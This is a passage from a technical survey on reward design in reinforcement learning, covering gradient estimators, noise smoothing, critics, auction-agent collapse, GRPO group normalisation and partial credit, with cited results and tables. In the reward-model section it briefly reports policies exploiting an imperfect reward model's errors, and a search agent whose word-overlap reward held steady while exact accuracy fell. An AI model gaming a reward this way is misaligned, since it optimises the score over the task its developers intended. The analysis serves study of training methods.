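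The score-function gradient is reliable but noisy. Suh and colleagues bound its variance by a quantity that grows with episode length and the number of action dimensions, shrinks as $\sigma^2$ and the batch size increase, and doesn't depend on how steep the reward is. When they simulated one block pushing another through a spring-like contact, the pathwise gradient did better with a soft spring and the score-function gradient did better with one a hundred times stiffer.

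The choice of gradient estimator can also determine where training ends up. In one task, a ball transfers more momentum to a pivoting bar the closer it hits to the bar's edge, but none if it misses. Training with the pathwise gradient moved the aim past the edge and never recovered, while training with the score-function gradient settled on an aim a safe distance from the edge.

How often this matters in practice is less clear. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiments and then moved to standard simulated robots. They first built a simple test for jumps. If the rewards in a batch vary a lot, their slopes should vary too, and if they don't, the algorithm drops the pathwise estimate. The step fails this test whenever a batch contains both successes and failures. On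 the robot tasks, however, they got strong results without any test by weighting the two estimators at each time step according to their measured variance. They conclude that noise was the main obstacle there and that empirical bias played a minimal role.

That result concerns physics with contact and friction, where the return still has useful slopes between the jumps. It does not justify differentiating through a reward that consists only of steps, because that reward is flat between jumps.

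### Policy noise smooths the reward and moves the optimum

The noise in the agent's actions turns the step into a slope, so more noise spreads the slope further. At a distance $d$ below the threshold, the gradient is largest when $\sigma = d$. For the agent that starts 2.5 below, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2.5 increases the gradient more than 30,000-fold, from 0.000003 to 0.097.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that this smoothing follows the equation for heat spreading through a material. The expected value of an action drawn with Gaussian noise satisfies

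$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial (\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta^2}$$

with $\theta$ as position and $\sigma^2$ as time. The step is like a bar that starts hot on one side of $h$ and cold on the other. At first the temperature changes only at the boundary, and later there is a gradient far from it. Heat flow also erases fine detail, and running it backwards is unstable. Reducing the noise late in training therefore brings the jaggedness back.

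If training also adjusts $\sigma$, the gradient widens the spread of an agent below the threshold, and it is $(h-\theta)/\sigma$ times as large as the gradient on the mean. This ratio is 2 for the agent that starts 1 below the threshold and 5 for the agent that starts 2.5 below. For the second agent, though, five times 0.000003 is still far too small to learn from, so the designer has to set a wide enough spread at the start.

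Noise also changes which mean is best. The plain step hides this because a higher mean is always better, so consider an auction in which the prize is worth 10, a rival always bids 5, and the winner pays its own bid. Bids below 5 earn nothing and a bid of $a$ above 5 earns $10 - a$, so the ideal is to bid just over 5 and earn almost 5. For an agent that bids with mean $\theta$ and spread $\sigma$, write $z = (\theta - 5)/\sigma$. The expected payoff and its gradient are

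$$J(\theta) = (10-\theta)\,\Phi(z) - \sigma\varphi(z), \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{5}{\sigma}\,\varphi(z) - \Phi(z)$$

The first term of the gradient comes from the jump and pushes the bid up, but only near the threshold. The second comes from the cost of winning and pushes the bid down wherever the agent usually wins. The noisier the agent's bids, the further above the threshold the two terms balance. They balance at a mean bid of about 5.85 when $\sigma = 0.5$, which earns 3.92 on average, and at about 5.24 when $\sigma = 0.1$, which earns 4.72.

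A pathwise estimate contains only the second term. Following it lowers the bid at every value of $\theta$, even just above the threshold. An agent in Suh and colleagues' momentum task crosses the discontinuity in the same way.

Enough noise can smooth away the best behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper to stand, training failed with too little noise because the objective stayed jagged, and with too much because smoothing removed the optimum. They argue that policy gradients struggle with quadrotors because good policies occupy a narrow spike in the objective, which the noise averages away.

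### A flat critic gives the actor no direction

Many control algorithms never apply the reward to the policy directly. They train a second network, the critic, to predict the return $Q(s,a)$ from each state and action, and they train the policy, called the actor, to choose actions that the critic rates highly. In DDPG, short for deep deterministic policy gradient, the actor outputs a single action $\pi_\theta(s)$ and follows the critic's slope:

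$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\right]$$

This is a pathwise gradient through a learned function. If the true value is constant over ranges of actions, a perfectly accurate critic has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the actor doesn't change. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) prove in *The problem with DDPG* that this kind of learning can settle at a poor solution, even in a very simple control problem, when the environment is deterministic and rewards are rare. The actor and critic can then keep each other stuck, because an actor that doesn't change collects no new rewards, and without new rewards the critic stays flat.

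Real critics are never perfectly accurate, and their errors sometimes help. *CACTO-BIC* (2026) describes a one-dimensional task whose true value function has a jump between two regions. The critic network blurs the jump into a slope near the boundary, and the actor can follow that slope to the better region. But a network can also introduce slopes unrelated to the reward. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, trained a DDPG critic on a reward of 1 for actions in a narrow band around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The critic's surface was irregular across the whole range of actions, so its slopes were unreliable.

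What an agent learns from a stepped reward depends heavily on whether it ever reaches the threshold, as a materials problem shows. In *Acceleration of Crystal Structure Relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov (2025) trained agents to shift the atoms of a distorted crystal until the largest force on any atom fell below a set limit. They used TD3, a version of DDPG with two critics. One reward was the negative of the largest force, a second was the negative of its logarithm, and a third, the stepped one, was −1 for every move until the largest force fell below the limit. The stepped reward measures the real goal of finishing in as few moves as possible.

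They also tried two exploration methods. One added noise to each atom's movement, and the other disturbed the forces the agent observed, which kept its actions consistent with the crystal's symmetry. The table gives the best averages over five runs, with the remaining force in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

| Reward | Moves, noise in observations | Remaining force | Moves, noise in actions | Remaining force |
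|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 86 ± 25 | 8.9 ± 12.5 | 85 ± 16 | 2.8 ± 1.5 |
| Log force | 79 ± 22 | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 88 ± 18 | 3.5 ± 2.2 |
| Stepped | 79 ± 23 | 1.6 ± 1 | 89 ± 20 | 63.5 ± 50.2 |

With noise in the observations, the stepped reward did about as well as the others. With noise in the actions, it needed a similar number of moves but left far larger forces. Trukhan and colleagues suggest that a flat critic caused this. An action that leads to success $n$ moves later is worth $-(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, so all actions with the same $n$ have the same value. If the agent never finishes, every action appears to be worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the critic is flat everywhere. The explanation fits the results, since noise in the actions makes finishing less likely, but they didn't measure the critic's slope, and they call the explanation unverified.

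To fix this, they trained on a smooth reward first, then switched to the stepped one and gradually tightened the force limit. On a single aluminium structure, this let the agent match conjugate gradients, a standard optimisation method. When they trained one agent on many structures, the switch did not reliably help.

Na and Lee change the algorithm instead of the reward. Their Soft DDPG evaluates the critic at many noisy copies of the actor's action and moves towards the copies with higher values:

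$$\nabla_\theta J_\sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\bigl(\tilde a - \pi_\theta(s)\bigr)\,Q_\sigma(s,\tilde a)\right], \qquad \tilde a \sim \mathcal{N}(\pi_\theta(s), \sigma^2 I)$$

This is a score-function gradient that uses the critic's prediction in place of the sampled return, so computing it doesn't require the critic's slope. They compared it with DDPG on simulated robots with stepped rewards, using five training runs of a million time steps each for both methods.

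| Robot | Stepped reward | DDPG | Soft DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50 at each of six distance marks | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 to 3 per time step, in five speed bands | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 5 for every 0.5 m | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 2 for every 0.2 m | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 |
| Humanoid | 3 or 20 per time step for upright posture at set speeds | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |

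The gains on Ant and Walker2d and the loss on Humanoid are each about three times their standard errors. The difference on HalfCheetah is well within the noise. Because the rewards count distance, they can be used to estimate roughly how far some of the robots moved. The Walker2d agents covered little more than a metre with DDPG and about eight with Soft DDPG, while neither method moved the Hopper much beyond two metres.

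This can't all be credited to granularity, because most of the rewards Na and Lee wrote to replace the originals also arrive much less often. HalfCheetah comes closest to changing only granularity, since its agent still receives a speed reward at every step, and there the algorithms show no clear difference. The new rewards also have different scales from the originals, so the scores can't be used to measure how much the change hurt either algorithm. On the original smooth rewards, plain DDPG did better on most of the robots, including Hopper (1,244 against 884) and Walker2d (2,218 against 1,650), because the other algorithm smooths a function that was already smooth.

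The amount of smoothing mattered here too. Na and Lee tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.5 on Ant. Performance peaked at 0.2, fell at 0.5, and collapsed at 0.001, where the smoothing was negligible.

### Zero collapse: learning the task and then losing it

An agent that starts above a threshold can still fall below it. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents in a repeated version of the auction above. Each episode has five auctions against a rival that always bids 5. The agent pays for each win immediately and receives the value of its wins at the end of the episode. An agent that wins all five with bids just over 5 earns close to the maximum of 25, and one that loses all five earns 0.

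The agents began with a mean bid of 10 and a spread of 0.5, so at first they won every auction and roughly broke even. The gradient then points downwards, since winning with a lower bid earns more. Reward rises as the mean bid falls, until the mean approaches 5, where the jump in reward reverses the gradient. An update that is too large carries the bids past that point. The spread in these networks can shrink to 0.1, which puts a mean bid of 4.5 five spreads below the threshold. The agents then almost never win, so they get almost no gradient to lead them back, as in the last row of the first table.

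Kumar and colleagues trained each configuration with three random seeds for 500 epochs of 50 episodes each. They used REINFORCE and an actor-critic method whose critic predicts the value of each state.

| Method | Learning rate | Outcome of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $10^{-7}$ | all collapsed early |
| REINFORCE | $10^{-6}$ | two collapsed early, one stayed at low reward |
| REINFORCE | $10^{-5}$ | none reached a meaningful reward |
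| Actor-critic | $10^{-9}$ | none collapsed, but learning was slow |
| Actor-critic | $10^{-8}$ | all improved substantially, then collapsed |
| Actor-critic | $10^{-7}$ | all collapsed early |

Updates can be large even with these tiny learning rates, because the algorithm sums unscaled rewards over 250 decisions. The slowest actor-critic runs may have failed to reach the edge only because they ran out of time.

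The researchers then tried to prevent the collapse. One change set the learning rate afresh at each update,

$$\alpha_k = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert g_k\rVert^2 + 10^{-12}}}$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient, so that the parameters never move further than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This rule also enlarges small gradients, so a batch with a single win can move the policy as far as a batch full of wins. Another change concerned the last layer of the policy network. The original used ReLU, a function that outputs zero for every negative input and has no slope there. The replacement, softplus, is a smooth curve that always has some slope.

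| Version | REINFORCE runs ending with high reward | REINFORCE runs that collapsed | Actor-critic runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, ReLU output | 0 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
| Adaptive steps, ReLU output | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 2 of 9 |
| Fixed rate, softplus output | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 9 |
| Adaptive steps, softplus output | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 5 of 9 |

"High" here means an average of at least 5 out of 25 over the last 100 epochs, so it includes runs far from optimal. The adaptive versions also ran for 1,000 epochs instead of 500.

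Both changes clearly help REINFORCE. For the actor-critic, softplus seems to have mostly slowed learning. Six of its nine runs barely learned, and when Kumar and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs at learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, all six runs collapsed. REINFORCE with softplus also failed at a rate of $10^{-4}$, since large enough steps still cross the threshold.

The success of softplus also raises doubt about whether the jump in the payoff caused the networks to get stuck. A ReLU output can get stuck at zero even without a jump, because no gradient passes back through it when its input is negative. Kumar and colleagues didn't run the same networks on a payoff without a jump, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the jump from that of the output layer.

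Half of the 18 REINFORCE runs in each row of the table used a learned baseline. With the ReLU output and a fixed rate, the baseline changed none of the outcomes. With softplus at a rate of $10^{-5}$, reward without a baseline kept dropping and recovering, and the baseline removed most of the drops. The baseline helps while a batch still contains both wins and losses, because losses then push the policy away from losing bids. It stops helping once the wins are gone, because there is nothing to compare the losses with.

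The actor-critic runs had a further problem, which the researchers found by examining one run shortly before it collapsed. They fixed a state with two auctions left and varied the current bid. Simulation put the true value at about 10 for a losing bid and 15 for a bid just over 5, but the critic's predictions implied about 0 and −5. The critic had learned that future value was close to zero, so it treated a win as a pure cost. This gave the actor a signal to bid lower, which is the wrong direction, and smaller steps can't correct that. The researchers examined only one checkpoint of one run, so the result shows a possible cause of the collapses but not how common it is.

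### Telling a stall from a collapse in the logs

A stalled agent never found the reward, whereas a collapsed agent found it and lost it. Both end with a flat line near zero, so the first thing to compare is the highest reward in the run with the reward at the end. Kumar and colleagues use rules that translate easily to other tasks. In the auction, where the maximum is 25:

| Pattern in the reward | Label |
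|---|---|
| Zero in every epoch | stalled from the start |
| Peak below 1 | never reached a meaningful reward |
| Peak of at least 5, average of the last 100 epochs below 1 | collapsed |
| Same, and the last epoch at 5 or more came after the first fifth of training | collapsed late |

With a standard random initialisation instead of bids starting at 10, training stalled completely in 23 of 27 runs, which earned zero in every epoch.

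The reward curve can be misleading, though. The REINFORCE runs at the highest learning rate count as never having reached a meaningful reward, but their agents started well above the threshold and won at first. The early updates probably pushed the bids too low before reward could rise. Logging the share of episodes that clear the threshold would show this collapse, because the share would start high and drop to zero within a few updates, whereas in a true stall it is at or near zero from the first batch. Logging the mean and spread of the actions also helps, since in a collapse the mean usually shifts suddenly or the spread shrinks just before the successes stop.

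Each seed needs its own curve. If three runs collapse at different times, their average declines gently and looks like slow forgetting.

The size of the gradient is a less reliable sign. In REINFORCE without a baseline, it is exactly zero whenever every return in the batch is zero, whether the agent has stalled or collapsed. With a learned baseline or a critic, it can stay well above zero even when the updates have no consistent direction. The share of batches in which all rewards are equal is more informative, but it has to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that always succeeds also produces equal rewards.

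For an actor-critic method, a useful check is to fix a few states, vary the action, and plot both the critic's predictions and the returns from simulation. If both curves are flat around the current action, the agent has stalled on a plateau, and the natural remedy is wider noise or a starting point nearer the threshold. If the simulated returns rise across the threshold while the critic's predictions fall, the critic is pushing the agent toward the low-return side. It then makes more sense to go back to a checkpoint from before the agent's returns dropped and train the critic further before updating the actor again.

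## Allow for group-normalised rewards in language model training

GRPO, the standard algorithm for training language models on verifiable rewards, rescales the grader's rewards for each prompt before using them to weight the update. This rescaling changes how granularity affects training.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Training goes through four steps for each prompt:

1. The model samples a group of $G$ answers, often 8 or 16.
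2. A program or a reward model scores them, which gives the rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. The update weights every token of an answer by that answer's advantage.

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

In this section, $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards, not of the policy's actions. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Most versions also limit how far one update can move the policy, and some add a KL penalty.

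Subtracting the mean is an ordinary baseline. The division is what sets GRPO apart. Suppose the reward is binary and a fraction $\hat p$ of the group's answers are correct. The mean is then $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a correct answer gets $(1-\hat p)/\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ and a wrong one gets $-\hat p/\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. These simplify to the forms that Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) give in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*:

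$$\hat{A}_+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update for a prompt is exactly $\sigma$ times the difference between the average score-function gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. Without dividing by $\sigma$, it would be $\sigma^2$ times that difference.

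Group normalisation removes the scale and offset of binary rewards, so a grader that returns 1 and 0 gives the same advantages as one that returns 1 and −1, or 100 and 0. Doubling the binary reward on hard prompts to give them more weight has no effect because the multiplier scales the rewards and their standard deviation equally, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out.

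With three reward levels, the middle value matters only in groups that contain all three. Under the earlier reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, a group of four right answers and four abstentions gets advantages of 1 and −1, as does a group of four right answers and four errors. In groups of two, the middle value never matters, so answering has a higher expected advantage than abstaining whenever confidence is above 50 per cent. In large groups, $\sigma$ barely varies from one group to the next for a given prompt, so the threshold worked out earlier applies again.

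### Groups with equal rewards produce no update

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. For a binary reward and a model that solves the prompt with probability $p$, the chance of such a dead group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

This is under 1 per cent at $p = 0.5$ and $G = 8$. At $p = 0.05$, it is 66 per cent for $G = 8$ and 44 per cent for $G = 16$.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. It gives 44 per cent dead groups at $G = 8$ and 17 per cent at $G = 64$. Larger groups can't remove all of them, since the model solved 11 per cent of the problems on either all 64 attempts or none. In an actual GRPO run on the MATH benchmark with groups of 8, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found dead groups in 59 per cent of training steps, rising from 54 per cent early on to 62 per cent late. A rise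 is expected if the model is improving, because it gets all 8 answers right on more prompts. Where training includes a KL penalty, dead groups still affect the model, because the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model with no reward to oppose it.

This is the plateau problem from the previous section, occurring within each prompt. A finer reward can break the ties. Partial credit, such as the share of unit tests passed, separates some failing answers, and a continuous score separates nearly all of them. The next section covers how much partial credit to give.

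### Small gaps can count as much as large ones

A continuous score creates a different problem, because normalisation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose one answer scores 0.51 and the other seven score 0.50. The mean is 0.50125, so the best answer is 0.00875 above it, and the standard deviation is 0.0033. Its advantage is 2.65, exactly as if it were the only correct answer in the group. Setting the constant $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, a typical value, only lowers the advantage to 2.57.

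The effect of a gap between two answers' scores also depends on the other answers. If seven answers score 0.9 and one scores 1.0, the best answer's advantage is 3.0 higher than the others'. If one of the seven drops to 0, the best answer's advantage is only 0.33 higher than that of the answers still at 0.9, because the 0 widens the spread of scores.

Now suppose that all eight answers are equally good and a reward model's scores differ only through noise. A pass mark that they all cleared would have produced a dead group and no update. The continuous score produces a full-sized update in a random direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this. When rewards are noisy, the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a floor that grows as one over the reward variance, so halving the spread of the scores quadruples it. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*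 (2025), removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference for maths problems with binary rewards. (An alternative is to keep the division and merge near-equal scores first, as Viswanathan and colleagues do. A later section covers their method.)

The same arithmetic applies to small bonuses. A designer might add at most 0.01 for good formatting, expecting it to matter little next to a correctness reward of 1. In a group where every answer is wrong, only the bonus differs between answers, and the division scales that difference up to the size a difference in correctness would have. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this for agents that earned a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. The reward could change an episode's return by only a bounded amount, but normalisation removed that limit on its effect,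 and training collapsed.

Amplification doesn't always do visible harm. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music in reply to Reddit requests that several people had answered. The usual method rewards a title if one randomly chosen person had suggested it. The researchers tried two rewards that used everyone's suggestions. The fractional reward equalled the share of people who had named the title, and the binary reward was 1 if anyone had.

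The fractional version is risky in theory. If only one generated list in a group contains a suggested title, that list gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the title or all 40 did. With a binary reward and groups of 8, the divisor stays between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards in the group are equal. One fractional run, on Llama 3.2 3B, diverged after about 850 steps, but it had no control on list length. With that control added, on a different model with 2 billion parameters, the two rewards finished within 0.1 points of each other in recall, the share of people's suggestions that the model's list contained. Both beat the one-person reward by about 1.6 points. Pooling the suggestions mattered far more than whether the pooled reward was binary, partly because pooling cut the share of comparisons with no signal from 55 to 12 per cent on the film data.

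### What GRPO maximises when the reward is binary

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. In a large group, $\hat p$ is close to the true success rate $p$, so the average update for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The first step holds because the expected value of a binary reward is $p$ and a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The second is the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while plain REINFORCE does so on the average of $p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and also show that training only on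 a model's correct answers, with equal total weight for each prompt, performs gradient ascent on something close to $\log p$.

The derivative of each objective gives the weight on a small improvement in $p$. With groups of 8, the weights differ greatly from their large-group limits. The table includes MaxRL, which approximates $\log p$ by dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation.

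| Success rate $p$ | $p$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | GRPO, groups of 8 | $\log p$ | MaxRL, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

In theory, GRPO gives very hard and very easy prompts far more weight than prompts of medium difficulty. With groups of 8, most of that extra weight disappears because these prompts usually produce dead groups, in which every response gets the same reward and the advantages are all zero. The weight can't exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, however hard the prompt is.

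Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transforms to $p$ itself. All of them rise with $p$, so a model that can solve every prompt has the same optimum under each. They accept that the choice of objective may affect the path of training. For a model that can't solve every prompt, the weights also influence which prompts it ends up solving.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026) introduced MaxRL in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* and compared it with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, using groups of 16 for 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's accuracy on a single attempt. In seven of eight comparisons, it was also more likely than both GRPO and the base model to succeed at least once in many attempts. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answers, it needed 2.3 to 19 times fewer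 attempts than GRPO. In a much smaller test on procedurally generated mazes, leave-one-out training (which maximises $p$) with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the extra weight GRPO puts on easy prompts contributes to its loss of variety, but they haven't tested this. MaxRL currently works only for binary rewards.

The division also weakens the KL penalty. Earlier, with the raw binary reward, the best policy multiplied the base model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO as a series of rounds, each of which finds the best policy for advantages computed from the previous one. In his formula, the multiplier becomes

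$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the success rate in the previous round. The square root is at most one half, so the penalty acts as if $\beta$ were at most half its nominal value. Take a base model that is right 10 per cent of the time and $\beta = 1$. The best policy under the raw reward is right 23 per cent of the time, whereas repeated GRPO rounds settle at about 45 per cent. A penalty strength that someone tuned without the division won't carry over.

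### Why an accurate reward model can still give slow training

Without the division, the spread of the rewards affects how fast a model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in reward models. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, which doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The objective is then nearly flat around the current policy. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum.

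To test this, they trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on several rewards. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate it and built a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All were on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
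|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Six is a small sample, and the squeezed model lowers the correlation with accuracy. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors.

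Coarsening a reward can raise or lower its variance. If the scores of a policy's answers are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.0033. A pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 raises it to 0.25, the maximum for rewards between 0 and 1, while a threshold of 0.7 lowers it to zero. A threshold in the middle of the policy's current range can therefore speed up learning, but it discards all differences between answers on the same side of it.

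These experiments used a leave-one-out baseline, which preserves the size of the gaps between scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, so it would cancel any effect that shrank them all by the same factor. But if the scores also contain noise that doesn't shrink, the division amplifies the noise along with the signal.

### Dropping the division or discarding dead groups

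The leave-one-out method, RLOO, compares each answer with the mean of the other $G-1$ answers. Bay and Yearick show that the resulting advantage differs from the one obtained by subtracting the group mean only by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which the learning rate can absorb. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group mean and omits the division, so it is equivalent to RLOO up to this factor, apart from a separate change to how it treats answer length. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu and colleagues keep the division but discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and sample more prompts until the batch is full.

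| Method | When all rewards are equal | Advantage of 0.51 among seven at 0.50 | Binary objective in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no update | 2.65 | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| Leave-one-out | no update | 0.01 | $p$ |
| GRPO without division | no update | 0.009 | $p$ |
| GRPO, dead groups replaced | another prompt takes the slot | 2.65 | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |

Dropping the division restores the meaning of gap sizes but does not help with dead groups. For reliable binary rewards, the evidence that dropping it matters is mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the division works as an adaptive step size. In the paper's model, a prompt's objective curves less when its reward variance is low, so a larger step is safe. On maths problems at 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation beat both no division and a single divisor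 for all prompts. At 7 billion, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an 80-step test at 1 billion parameters in which dropping both the division and the length normalisation gave 52.9 and 54.4 per cent on two seeds, against 52.6 for a standard run. That difference is about as large as the difference between seeds.

With several rewards, removing the division can make results worse. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct format separately. With the division, 76 per cent of outputs had the right format. Without it, none did, although average accuracy was nearly the same (29 against 30 per cent). A plausible reason is that the division had been amplifying format differences in groups that tied on correctness. Such amplification can help a model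 learn a minor goal the designer wants, even though it also makes a stray bonus dangerous. Normalising each reward separately before adding them worked better than either method, with 81 per cent correct format and 33 per cent accuracy.

Discarding dead groups gives every slot in the batch a usable comparison, and Yu and colleagues reached the same performance in fewer training steps. The catch is the extra sampling. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), sampling one prompt until it has both a success and a failure takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ answers on average, which is 3 at $p = 0.5$ but 20 at $p = 0.05$. When Li and colleagues tried discarding groups on their recommendation task, it gained little and tripled the time per step. (Singh and colleagues avoid this cost by predicting which prompts will give mixed results, for a small gain that a later section covers.)

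*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding dead groups biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty. But dead groups contribute nothing to the reward gradient, so replacing them with other prompts leaves the relative weights unchanged. It also doesn't help the hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* raises their share by giving them more samples.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a related complaint about the groups that remain. It calculates that on hard prompts, discarding groups raises the average advantage of wrong answers, in absolute size, much more than that of correct ones. This is true of the averages, but the advantages within each remaining group don't change and still sum to zero. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies the more substantial problem that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. At $p = 0.05$, the large-group formula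 gives a correct answer an advantage of 4.4, but a group of 8 can give at most 2.65, and only larger groups raise that limit.

Discarding tied groups also depends on the reward being coarse. With a continuous score, hardly any group has exactly equal rewards, so a rule that discards only exact ties keeps groups whose rewards differ only by noise. To filter continuous rewards, a designer has to set a minimum spread, and a sensible starting point is how much the score varies when the same grader marks the same answer twice.

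## Decide how much partial credit to give a final result

When a program can check a finished result, the designer still has to decide what a near miss is worth. Code that passes nine of its ten tests could earn 0.9 or nothing. (Rewards for steps along the way raise different problems, which the next section covers.)

It helps to ask first whether the goal can be partly met. Code that fails a test is usually useless, so the goal is pass/fail and partial credit is only a training aid. A box drawn around an object in a photo can be roughly right or almost exactly right, and if the difference matters to whoever uses it, a pass/fail reward leaves out part of the goal.

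### The case for a ramp

Practitioners often advise making rewards continuous. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compares a binary reward to a cliff and a continuous reward to a ramp. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, a binary reward gives the group no update. A continuous reward can score two wrong answers differently, so the agent can still learn from them. In one of Verma's runs, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths with right/wrong rewards, about 70 per cent of the steps had zero reward and zero loss.

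This argument shows that the agent gets a gradient, but not that the gradient leads to correct answers. Verma acknowledges this and gives an example. A search agent answered questions from retrieved documents, and its reward was F1, a measure of word overlap that balances how much of the answer appears in the reference against how much of the reference appears in the answer. F1 stayed at 0.50 during training while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

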